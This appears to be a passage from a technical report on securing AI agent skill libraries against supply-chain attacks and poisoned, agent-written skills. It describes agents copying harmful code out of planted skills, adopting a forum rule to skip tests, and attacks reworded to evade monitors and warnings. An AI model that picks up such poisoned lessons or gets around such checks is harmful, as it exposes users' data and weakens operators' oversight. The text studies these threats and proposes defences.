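The Tensorlake compromise followed in October. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's npm package as malicious. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) confirmed that the package's worm could republish other packages. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, adds that the worm produces cryptographically valid Sigstore attestations for the packages it republishes with a victim's stolen credentials. The malicious version was available for a few hours, and version 0.5.145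 replaced it.

The claim about attestations concerns the other packages that a victim owns, and doesn't establish that version 0.5.144 had an attestation of its own. Security Boulevard (2026) similarly reported that packages from Mistral AI and UiPath appeared to have valid provenance in the May outbreak, but called those attestations forged. A made-up signature would fail verification, but if the worm used a stolen identity to obtain a real certificate, the signature would be genuine and only the description of the build would be false. Cross's account fits this second possibility better.

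Cross also reports that the worm deletes the user's files if it detects that someone has revoked the stolen GitHub tokens. People with an infected machine therefore need to disconnect it and stop the worm before changing their credentials, whereas in 2025 CISA advised replacing credentials immediately.

Software that verifies an attestation should check its contents as well as its signature, and reject any repository, workflow or branch other than those specified in advance. The TanStack releases would have passed even this check. npm has since added an approval step. For trusted publishing settings created after 3 September 2026, a workflow can by default only *stage* a release, which npm holds until a maintainer approves it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), the maintainer can approve it only once a malware scan has finished. A TanStack maintainer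 would probably have noticed 84 unplanned releases. Maintainers can still allow a workflow to publish directly, though, and many will want to because it is faster.

### A repository name that changed hands

Trusted publishing also depends on npm recognising the right repository. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm recorded only the repository's name, and GitHub names can pass from one owner to another. GitHub's identity token also included permanent numbers for the repository and its owner, but npm didn't check them. Someone who acquired a name that a maintainer had given up could therefore have published new versions of the maintainer's package.

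Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined downloads a month. They averaged fewer than 700 each, so most were probably not widely used. Bloom tested the flaw only on its own package, and its researchers don't know whether anyone else exploited it. PyPI's version of trusted publishing already checked the owner's permanent ID number.

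An attestation would not have exposed the problem to most users. It would have been valid and would have named the new owner's repository, which had the same name as the old one.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days after the report. Trusted publishing settings now expire if nobody publishes with them within 48 hours. Smith (2026) calls this change small but useful in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*. The first successful release within that time ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement to Zorz, GitHub did not say whether it had done the same for settings already used before the change, which are the most likely to contain outdated names.

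Agents increase the risk because they install so many packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a programmer's, not counting dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Nothing suggests that this package was malicious at the time, but if it had been, an unsupervised agent would have had no particular reason not to install it.

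Skills have the same weakness when an agent fetches them by repository name. AIR has reported that someone took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. As a precaution, Hermes could store the repository's permanent number with the skill's address, which would take little effort.

### Pins that agents did not check

Coding agents can install *plugins*, which bundle skills with other code and settings. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it to the hash of one version in its repository. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the marketplace still displayed the reviewed version. If automatic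 updates were on, that code could be installed without the user clicking anything.

The missing protection is a single comparison after the download:

install only if hash(received code) = pinned hash.

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

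AIR Security argues that marketplaces could not fully solve the problem, because the agent on the user's computer turns the pin into files. This seems right, although AIR sells its own marketplace and pointed out that its customers were unaffected. Its estimate of millions of affected agents refers to agents with the flaw, not agents that were attacked.

The flaw affects organisations that had reviewed each plugin and recorded the hash of what they approved. That should have protected them even from a hostile repository owner, but a stored hash offers no protection until a program recomputes the hash from the current files and compares the two. A skill library that records hashes needs to make this check both when it installs a skill and when it loads one, because the background review in Hermes, or any program with access to the folder, can change the files in between.

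### A record for agent-written skills

If Hermes signed every skill it wrote, the signature on `deploy-k8s` would show that the user's own agent had produced the skill and that nobody had changed it since. The signature would still be valid if the agent had taken the rule to skip the tests from a forum. Chen and colleagues summarise the problem as "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." The poisoned skills in their experiments came from the system that was supposed to write them. A useful record therefore has to include what the agent read.

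In-toto's lists of inputs and outputs are a good starting point for recording a skill's origin. The inputs would be the task record, the outside pages, and any older skills the agent had in its context, and the output would be the new skill. A second person can sometimes repeat an ordinary build and check that the result has the same hash, but running a model again on the same task record will usually produce different text. Nobody can confirm a skill's origin this way, so people have to trust the program that kept the record.

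The model shouldn't write the provenance record, because a model misled by a forum post could leave the post out or describe it as official documentation. The agent program that fetches pages and runs commands can log each fetch and command as it happens. That program should also keep the signing key where the model can't use it, for the same reason that SLSA's level 3 keeps the key away from a project's build steps.

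An invented record for the third version of `deploy-k8s` might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill | `deploy-k8s`, version 3, with a hash of the whole folder |
| Change from version 2 | One line added: "Skip the tests before deploying" |
| Model and agent program | The exact version of each |
| Task | Deploy the billing service; 14 October 2026; hash of the task record |
| Sources read | The official Kubernetes guide and one forum answer, with a saved copy of each |
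| Skills in view | `k8s`, version 1.2; `run-tests`, version 5 |
| Evidence for the change | One session, in which the service started after the agent skipped the tests |
| Evidence against it | Four sessions in which the tests ran normally |
| Tests passed | The service started and answered a request |
| Approver | None yet |
| Signed by | The agent program |

Several of these fields follow the list Chen and colleagues recommend, which includes the exact change, the version of the system that wrote it, who contributed the evidence, and the records that support or contradict the new rule. A reviewer could see in a minute that the rule is based on one forum answer and that four other sessions contain no reason for it.

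Task records kept as provenance can contain customer data, passwords and private messages, so an operator may need to keep them in restricted storage and put only their hashes in the shared library. Saved copies of web sources take up space, but without them a reviewer may find that a forum answer the agent used has changed or disappeared.

Such records would also help with cleaning up. Let D(s) be the outside sources that the agent read while writing skill s, and V(s) the older skills in view at the time. The full lineage of s is then

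A(s) = D(s) ∪ V(s) ∪ the lineage A(r) of every skill r in V(s).

If a source turns out to be false, the operator can search the provenance records for every skill derived from it, including skills written months later by an agent that never saw the source.

The search will also return clean skills, because an agent doesn't use everything it reads. In the *EVOMAL* experiments, it would have listed all 120 skills that each model wrote with a planted skill in view, though nearly half of DeepSeek's and about three quarters of GPT-OSS's were clean. These lists are still much shorter than a whole library, and they would include copies that the agent had renamed or rewritten. Over many rounds, though, most skills may have at least one suspect ancestor, and the search would then rule out few of them.

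### Requiring independent support

A record of who contributed the evidence also lets a system decide whether it has enough. Chen and colleagues tried this as a defence against poisoned experience. Their rule blocked a new pattern unless it had support from at least three users and three *clusters* (groups of records that seem to share an origin). It also rejected patterns that depended mostly on one contributor and penalised records with very similar wording.

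When three of the 30 records in a batch were hostile, data-leaking behaviour got into the skill in all 25 trials without the rule and in none with it. The rule also accepted the one honest pattern tested, which had support from five varied sessions.

This result is promising, but the test was weak. All the hostile records came from a single cluster, so a rule that required three clusters was almost certain to block them. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the system already knew which records belonged together, which may be the hardest part in practice. The test included only one honest pattern, so it provides almost no evidence about how many good lessons the rule would reject.

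The rule's main weakness is that someone with several accounts may be able to pass for several independent users, since the rule provides no way to tell who controls an account. Its value therefore depends on how hard accounts are to get. It might work well inside a company, where each account belongs to an employee, and poorly on a free public service where anyone can register under any number of names.

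Counting users also doesn't help when honest users' agents all learned from the same outdated web page. A stricter rule could group all records that share a user, an outside source or an earlier version of the skill, and then count the groups. This would keep a bad skill from gaining support through the agents that follow it, since their records would all share that skill. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a pattern still appears when agents work without the skill. The stricter count would need complete records of what each agent read, and no published experiment has measured how well it works.

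Any such rule slows learning, especially from rare problems. Suppose 100 users each contribute one record to a batch, and each user has a 1 in 20 chance of running into a particular problem. At least three users will run into it in about 88% of batches, so the lesson will soon be learned. If the chance is only 1 in 200, at least three will run into it in about 1.4% of batches, so the lesson might take a very long time to be learned, even if it is correct and important.

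An agent with one user could never meet the requirement. Most Hermes users run the assistant for themselves, so the rule would have to depend on something other than the number of people. For example, it might require that the official documentation and the agent's own test agree, or that a person approve the skill.

### Built and proposed systems for skills

Ordinary packages have had signing tools for years, but most skills don't use them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that ClawHub, for example, did not require signatures for publication in February 2026.

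Bhardwaj's system, SkillFortify, works out which versions of a set of skills are safe to use together and writes them to a *lockfile*, a list that fixes each skill and its dependencies to exact versions. The file has fields for signed attestations, but Bhardwaj postponed signing to a second version. Another tool, MCPShield, stores hashes of the settings for servers that give agents access to outside tools, so it can detect later changes to those settings.

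| System or proposal | What it records or checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Source address and hash of skills from outside; a ledger of edits | Built |
| Claude Code and Codex | Fixes for the pinning flaw in plugins | Built |
| MCPShield | Hashes of tool server settings | Built |
| SkillFortify lockfile | Exact versions, dependencies and analysis results | Built |
| SkillFortify signing | Signatures on skills | Planned |
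| Anything2Skill | Source document, position and excerpt for each skill | Built for research |
| Independent-support rule | Number and variety of contributors | Small pilot |
| Evidence history for each learned rule | Supporting and contradicting task records | Proposed |
| *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* | Approval and fingerprints for each edit | Proposed |

The systems that have been built mostly protect files that already exist. Anything2Skill comes closest to the record that agent-written skills need, but its record would also need the other inputs, including the older skills the model could see, and a signature from something other than the model.

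SkillFortify also gives each skill a trust score based partly on provenance, so a valid signature could make a malicious skill look more trustworthy. Under Bhardwaj's rules, more positive evidence never lowers the score, and the score of an unmaintained skill declines over time. The TanStack attacker's releases had valid attestations, which such a system would treat as positive evidence. Someone who took over an abandoned skill and began making small updates, as right9ctrl did with event-stream, could stop its score from falling. A safer system would treat a missing or unexpected signature as a reason to reject a skill, and would use a valid one only to let the skill proceed to the next check.

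## Approving, confining and removing agent-written tools

Even when a skill has a complete provenance record, someone has to decide whether an agent may use it. An operator can approve or reject the skill before it enters the library, limit what it can do when it runs, and remove it if it proves harmful.

### Human approval

Hermes Agent has a setting, `skills.write_approval`, which Nous Research leaves off by default. When it is on, Hermes holds every new skill, edit and deletion until the user approves it, whether the change came from a conversation or the background review. The user can compare the old and new text line by line. Nous Research suggests the setting for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned.

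Approval works best when the problem is visible in the change. If the agent added "Skip the tests before deploying" to `deploy-k8s`, most programmers would ask why. The problem with `identify_pii_columns` would be much harder to catch, because its code was fine for the customer database and a reviewer would have had to imagine someone running it on medical records.

The main drawback is the time that reviewing takes. The background review runs about once every ten turns, so someone who has 50 exchanges a day with Hermes could face five batches of changes. Reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* needed at least 15 minutes per skill. At that speed, even one change per batch would take over an hour a day, and few people would keep that up. Hermes also lets the user approve everything queued with one command. In messaging apps it shortens the comparison, so someone approving changes on a phone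 may not have seen all of the text.

### Automatic admission rules

An automatic rule can reduce the number of changes a person has to review. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each task record into subtasks and works out whether each one succeeded or failed because of a skill, the agent's own exploration or something in the environment. A subtask can change the library only if it succeeded and the agent discovered something reusable. The system merges similar discoveries into one edit and makes no edit if the evidence is weak.

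Liu and colleagues tested this on two coding benchmarks with three models. In all six combinations, the agents outperformed agents without skills, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. On one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, two less selective ways of learning from task records lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.1 and 1.0 points. These differences are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so 0.9 points is less than one task. The results suggest that an operator loses little performance by being selective, but they don't establish that strict admission makes agents better.

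Like Voyager's critic, though, the rule measures usefulness, not safety. Skipping the tests got the web service running, so the system might well count it as a reusable discovery.

### A warning in the agent's instructions

In *EVOMAL*, Wu and colleagues also tested ways to stop agents from copying harmful code out of old skills. The most successful was a four-line warning in the agent's standing instructions. It tells the agent that code in a retrieved skill may be falsely presented as required, and to copy only what the user's task needs.

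In the main attack, 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks produced a harmful skill, depending on the model. The warning cut this to at most 1.8%, and none of the harmful code contacted the test server. The highest rate with the warning in any experiment was 6.7%, or one task out of 15.

The instruction has to be specific. A shortened version and a paraphrase worked about as well as the original. Two vaguer versions, which urged caution without telling the agent to refuse to copy, only lowered DeepSeek's rate from 41.8% with no warning to 30.1% and 31.4%. Many operators would probably write something closer to the vaguer versions.

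Wu and colleagues then rewrote the attack in six ways to get around the warning, and DeepSeek's rate never exceeded 1.3%. They did not test an attacker who has read the exact warning and tunes an attack against it. The warning also addresses only one kind of copying, so it gives an agent no reason to doubt a bad lesson from a forum or an honest mistake in its own code.

The measured drawbacks were small. Agents also copied harmless helper code less often, with the largest drop in DeepSeek, from 13.7% to 2.0% of tasks. No model completed significantly fewer tasks. However, a task counted as completed if the agent submitted any solution within 15 steps, so the experiment would not have detected worse solutions.

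### What quarantine guarantees

A warning works only if the model obeys it, so Wu and colleagues propose a second defence that works even if the model copies everything it sees. It divides the library into two parts. Agents can retrieve skills only from the first, where a trusted reviewer has signed every entry and listed it in a log that agents can't change. Everything an agent writes goes into the second, a quarantine that the retrieval system never searches.

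Let hₜ be the share of tasks in round t that produce a harmful skill, and eₜ the share that would do so because of skills an attacker planted in the searchable part. Wu and colleagues prove that

hₜ ≤ eₜ + ε,

where ε is the negligible chance that the agent forges a signature. Agent-written copies add almost nothing to the total, so the infection can't grow from round to round. If the operator removes the planted skills, eₜ becomes zero and the spread ends.

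The quarantine does not prevent the first compromise. As long as the planted skills stay in the searchable part of the library, the agent will keep retrieving them and copying their code into new ones. DeepSeek could write a harmful skill in about 40% of tasks in every round. The quarantine would keep these new skills away from later tasks, but each one could still run during the task in which the agent wrote it.

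The proof also depends on two conditions that may be hard to meet in practice. The agent must have no way to get the reviewer to sign its work, and text from the library must reach the model only through retrieval. An error message or memory summary that quotes a quarantined skill would violate the second condition.

The larger drawback is that the agent can't reuse anything it has learned. An operator who wants a self-improving agent has to let the reviewer move good skills into the searchable part, and then safety depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to be very accurate to stop the spread. In the earlier hypothetical outbreak, each harmful skill left 1.35 surviving copies per round. A reviewer who wrongly approved one in ten harmful skills would reduce that to 0.135, and the outbreak would die out quickly, though each wrongly approved skill could still do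 damage before then.

### Code that runs before anyone checks it

Wu and colleagues compared the warning with two automatic filters, using DeepSeek on the same 153 tasks. One filter rejected new skills that matched a known harmful pattern. The other dropped retrieved skills that were suspiciously similar to the task.

| Defence | Tasks that added a harmful skill to the library | Times harmful code contacted the test server |
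|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 62 |
| Filter on new skills | 0% | 49 |
| Filter on similarity | 32.0% | 48 |
| Warning | 0.7% | 0 |

The filter on new skills kept the library clean but didn't protect the task in progress, because the agent ran its new tool before saving it. The code had already contacted the server 49 times before the filter checked it. In a real attack, each contact could have stolen passwords. Any check made when a tool is saved has this gap, including human approval and quarantine. The filter also flagged 17% of harmless helpers with a similar form, and a small change to the harmful code raised the rate to 38.6%.

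The similarity filter removed none of the planted skills, so the fall from 41.8% to 32.0% was probably chance. Two runs of the same experiment can therefore differ by about ten percentage points, which makes the other results less certain. For example, the rate fell to 30.7% when the agent saw three old skills instead of five, but this may not be a real improvement. Cutting the agent's budget from 15 steps to five reduced the rate to 21.6%, mostly by stopping the agent before it had finished writing.

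### Whether to scan an agent's own skills

Hermes scans every skill that a user installs from a registry or website. If the scanner rates one as dangerous, the user can't override the decision. The scan is optional for skills that the agent writes itself. The setting that controls it, `skills.guard_agent_created`, is separate from write approval and is off by default in the source code.

According to a comment in that code, this is because the agent can already run the same commands through the terminal without any check, so scanning its skills would add friction and little security.

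This is a reasonable argument about the current task. An agent misled by a web page can run a harmful command directly, and a scan of its skill folder won't stop it. False alarms are also a problem, since the best of the four detectors in *EVOMAL* flagged 19% of clean agent-written skills.

The argument is weaker for later tasks. A terminal command runs once, for the request that led to it, but a stored skill can run again months later for a different request, when neither the user nor the agent remembers where it came from. If a flawed procedure has a 1% chance of causing harm each time it runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run is 1% for a single command and 63% for a skill that the agent uses 100 times. Wu and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which a missed infection can affect every later task but a false alarm only requires a retry.

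The terminal now has some checks too. According to Nous Research, in the default mode a second model assesses the risk of commands and approves the low-risk ones. A skill may also be used under different conditions from those it was written in. An agent might write a skill inside an isolated container, where a careless command does no harm, and use it after the user has switched to running commands directly on the computer.

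An agent's access to the terminal is a poor reason to exempt its skills from checks. But this particular scan may not help much, because a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns will miss most bad lessons. Leaving the scan off is defensible for a single user on a personal computer. When several people's agents share a library, it makes more sense to turn the scan on and have a person review flagged skills, because one missed skill can affect the whole team.

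### Limits while a skill runs

Some harmful skills will pass any check, and new code can run before it is checked, so operators also need to limit what a running skill can access. The general rule, called *least privilege*, is to give a program only the access its task requires.

Hermes doesn't follow this rule by default. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration*, commands run directly on the user's computer with no isolation, and the agent can access the same files as the user. A skill for renaming photos would therefore also have access to tax records stored on the same computer.

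The user can instead have commands run in a Docker container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. The container drops special system privileges, limits the number of processes, and can access only the folders the user has shared with it. Another setting cuts off all network access, which would stop a skill from sending stolen data anywhere. Many skills for editing files or analysing data don't need a network, but `deploy-k8s` must reach the cluster. For a skill like this, an operator would want a firewall that allows connections to the cluster and blocks everything else.

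Hermes normally keeps one container running and shares it between sessions, so installed packages, changed files and background processes carry over from one task to the next. Anything a harmful skill leaves behind in the container carries over too. Another setting gives each conversation a fresh container, but skills saved in the agent's library remain under both settings.

Passwords and access keys need separate protection. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* says that Hermes's file-editing tools can't write to the places where systems usually keep these credentials, and that the user can't override this from the chat. According to Nous Research's *Code Execution*, Hermes also removes keys from the environment in which the agent's scripts run.

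Both protections have gaps. Terminal commands on the user's own computer keep access to the home folder so that programs such as `git` can find the user's saved logins, but a harmful command could find them too. A skill can also list required keys, and Hermes passes them to the skill's scripts once the user has supplied them. A reviewer should treat that list as a request for access and check whether the skill needs each key.

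### Monitoring a skill's actions

Operators can also have a program watch the agent's actions and block those that look dangerous. Ying and colleagues tried this in *SkillJack*, along with a model that reviewed new skills before the library stored them. They used 15 tasks on one system, SkillX.

| Defence on SkillX | Tasks that still triggered a violation, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Review before storage | 1 |
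| Monitoring of actions | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

This result probably overstates how well the review works. The reviewer blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned skills. But the test counted a violation only if a similar AI judge or a list of patterns flagged the selected skill, so the review removed many of the skills that could have counted as violations.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the two defences interfered with each other, because removing some skills led the system to pick others whose actions the monitor's patterns did not cover. That is plausible and a good reason to test defences together, but a difference of two tasks in 15 could easily be chance.

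The monitor did badly when Ying and colleagues moved it to a second system, Anything2Skill. Its 16 patterns left the violation rate at 85.0% because the skills there described the same actions in different words. Expanding the list to 54 patterns lowered the rate to 20.0%, but they wrote the new patterns after seeing what the old ones had missed, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar skills. A limit on network access doesn't depend on how a skill is worded.

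### Four levels of verification

If an agent has to ask a person before every risky action, the person may soon start approving requests without reading them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes giving more freedom to skills that someone has checked, so that the agent makes fewer requests.

The proposal divides actions into *reversible* and *irreversible* ones. An action is reversible if the system can undo it alone, as it can a change to a local file that it has backed up. Sending an email, making a payment and deleting a file on someone else's server are irreversible. Every skill may take reversible actions, with the system ready to restore the earlier state. For irreversible actions, the rules depend on the skill's verification level and its declared list of the actions it needs.

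| Level | What someone has established | Irreversible action on the list | Irreversible action not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Needs approval every time | Needs approval every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its list | Goes ahead automatically | May need a person's approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests that try to make it misbehave | Goes ahead automatically | May need a person's approval |
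| Formal | A computer-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | Goes ahead automatically | May need a person's approval |

The system records every irreversible action at all four levels. For tested and formal skills, it also compares the record with what actually happened. If E is the set of effects that the skill had on the outside world and A is the set of actions that the system approved and carried out, the two must match one to one:

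E = A.

If an effect is missing from A, something bypassed the approval step. If A contains an entry with no matching effect, the record is wrong. The system stops the session in either case.

An entry on the list can be as narrow as connections to one named server or changes to files in one folder. For `deploy-k8s`, the list might include only connections to the company's cluster. An attempt to send a file to another server would then stand out, even if the code looked ordinary.

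The proposal is inconsistent about how to handle that attempt. One part requires refusing any action that is not on the list, while another allows a person to approve it. Refusing seems better for an agent that works overnight, because an approval request would either wait until morning or go to an automatic rule.

Self-evolving agents are harder to handle because every revision starts again as unverified. If the agent improves `deploy-k8s` every week, the skill may rarely get past the lowest level, and the user will keep getting approval requests. The agent could instead keep using the last verified version and collect its improvements for a monthly review.

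The levels also don't prevent a skill from taking an allowed action that is a bad idea. A version of `deploy-k8s` that skips the tests connects to the same cluster as one that runs them, so it could reach the "tested" level and still deploy a broken service. The levels would limit the damage from a skill that steals data much more than the damage from a bad lesson.

This design is not yet proven. Its author works for Enclawed, whose open-source software the proposal builds on. The paper describes the highest level as aspirational and gives no measurements of how many approval requests the levels would avoid.

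### Deleting the source is not enough

If an operator discovers that a web page or task record has taught the agent something harmful, the obvious response is to delete the record. Ying and colleagues tested this with 25 tasks under three conditions. They again counted a violation when their detectors flagged content presented to the agent.

| Condition | Tasks with a violation, out of 25 |
|---|---|
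| The agent sees the hostile record itself | 17 |
| The agent uses skills made from hostile records | 10 |
| The same, after deletion of the records | 8 |

The reported 80.0% persistence rate after deletion is eight violations divided by the original ten. With so few violations, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The ratio also doesn't show that the same tasks failed both times. Deleting the records did not change the skill library, so the fall from ten to eight may just reflect the model making slightly different choices on a second run.

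The basic finding doesn't depend on the percentage, because the deletion process didn't check for skills made from the deleted material. A user who clears an agent's history, perhaps after reading about an attack, could reasonably believe the problem is gone while the skill still works.

Ying and colleagues recommend attaching each skill's source to the skill, so that deleting a record prompts a review of everything derived from it. Li also treats provenance and rollback as standard parts of managing a skill library.

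### Deletion by name and by lineage

Suppose the agent had `deploy-k8s` in view when it wrote three other skills, and had those three in view when it wrote five more.

| Skill written from `deploy-k8s` | Skills written from that skill |
|---|---|
| `deploy-billing` | `deploy-invoices`, `migrate-billing` |
| `deploy-staging` | `preview-branch`, `nightly-deploy` |
| `hotfix` | `hotfix-database` |

All nine skills contain the rule to skip the tests. If the operator deletes `deploy-k8s`, the rule remains in the other eight. Searching for that name would not find them, and searching for the rule's exact wording would miss any skill in which the agent had rephrased it.

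To delete by lineage, the operator searches the provenance records instead. Starting from the bad skill, the operator finds every skill the agent wrote with it in view, then every skill written with any of those in view, and repeats this until a round turns up no new skills. Here the first round turns up three skills, the second five and the third none, so the search ends with all nine found, including the bad skill itself.

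If the system never recorded what the agent had in its context when it wrote `deploy-staging`, the search will miss that skill and the two that came from it, finding only six of the nine. The records also have to outlast the skills. If Hermes had archived `deploy-staging` after a month without use, the operator would still need its record to find `preview-branch` and `nightly-deploy`. The operator would also need to search the archive, because a user could restore the old skill later.

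Merging widens the search because a merged skill has to inherit the lineage of every skill that went into it. If the agent merged `hotfix` with four clean skills, the result and everything written from it would belong on the list.

Moving all nine skills into quarantine is better than deleting them immediately, because a lineage search in a real library would also find some clean skills. A person can then read them and return the clean ones to the library. Reading all nine would take between two and five hours at the speed of the reviewers in *Agent Skills in the Wild*.

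### The order of recovery

The order of the remaining work matters, because a harmful skill can undo a repair if it is still running.

1. **Stop retrieval.** The operator first makes the suspect skill unavailable and pauses any scheduled jobs that use it. Removing the file isn't enough for sessions that are already open, because Hermes keeps the text of a loaded skill in the model's context until the session ends. A shared container can also keep a background process running after the skill has gone. The operator should close the open sessions and stop the container. If the harm seems to have spread, it is safer to stop the agent from using the library at all until the search is finished.

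2. **Trace the lineage.** The search for derived skills comes before any repair. Otherwise the agent could use one of the eight remaining skills as an example the next day and write the rule back into a clean `deploy-k8s`.

3. **Restore a clean version.** The right version is the last one from before the bad advice arrived, which may be much older than the last one from before anybody noticed. If the agent read the forum answer on 14 October and the user found the problem on 20 November, a backup from 1 November is no use. Restoring the whole library to early October would also throw away several weeks of good skills, so the operator should replace only those on the list. Hermes can restore `google-workspace` from its own bundled copy and reinstall `k8s` from OpenAI's repository. No outside copy of `deploy-k8s` exists, so the user needs to have saved earlier versions.

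4. **Replace exposed credentials.** If any of the skills contained code that could steal data, the operator should replace every password and key that they could reach, including those they had no reason to use. Doing this while a harmful skill is still running would give it the new credentials as well. With worms like the one in the Tensorlake package, it could also cause the loss of files. Once the affected machine is off the network and the skill has stopped, though, there is no reason to wait for the end of the search, and a second person can replace the credentials from a clean computer.

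5. **Retest.** The operator runs the original task again in an isolated environment with fake credentials, and checks both the result and any skill that the agent writes afterwards. Deleting the source record matters at this point, even though it did not remove the skill. If the agent can still find the forum answer in its history or on the web, it may learn the same rule again. Keeping write approval on for the next few weeks would let the user catch that before the rule returns to the library.
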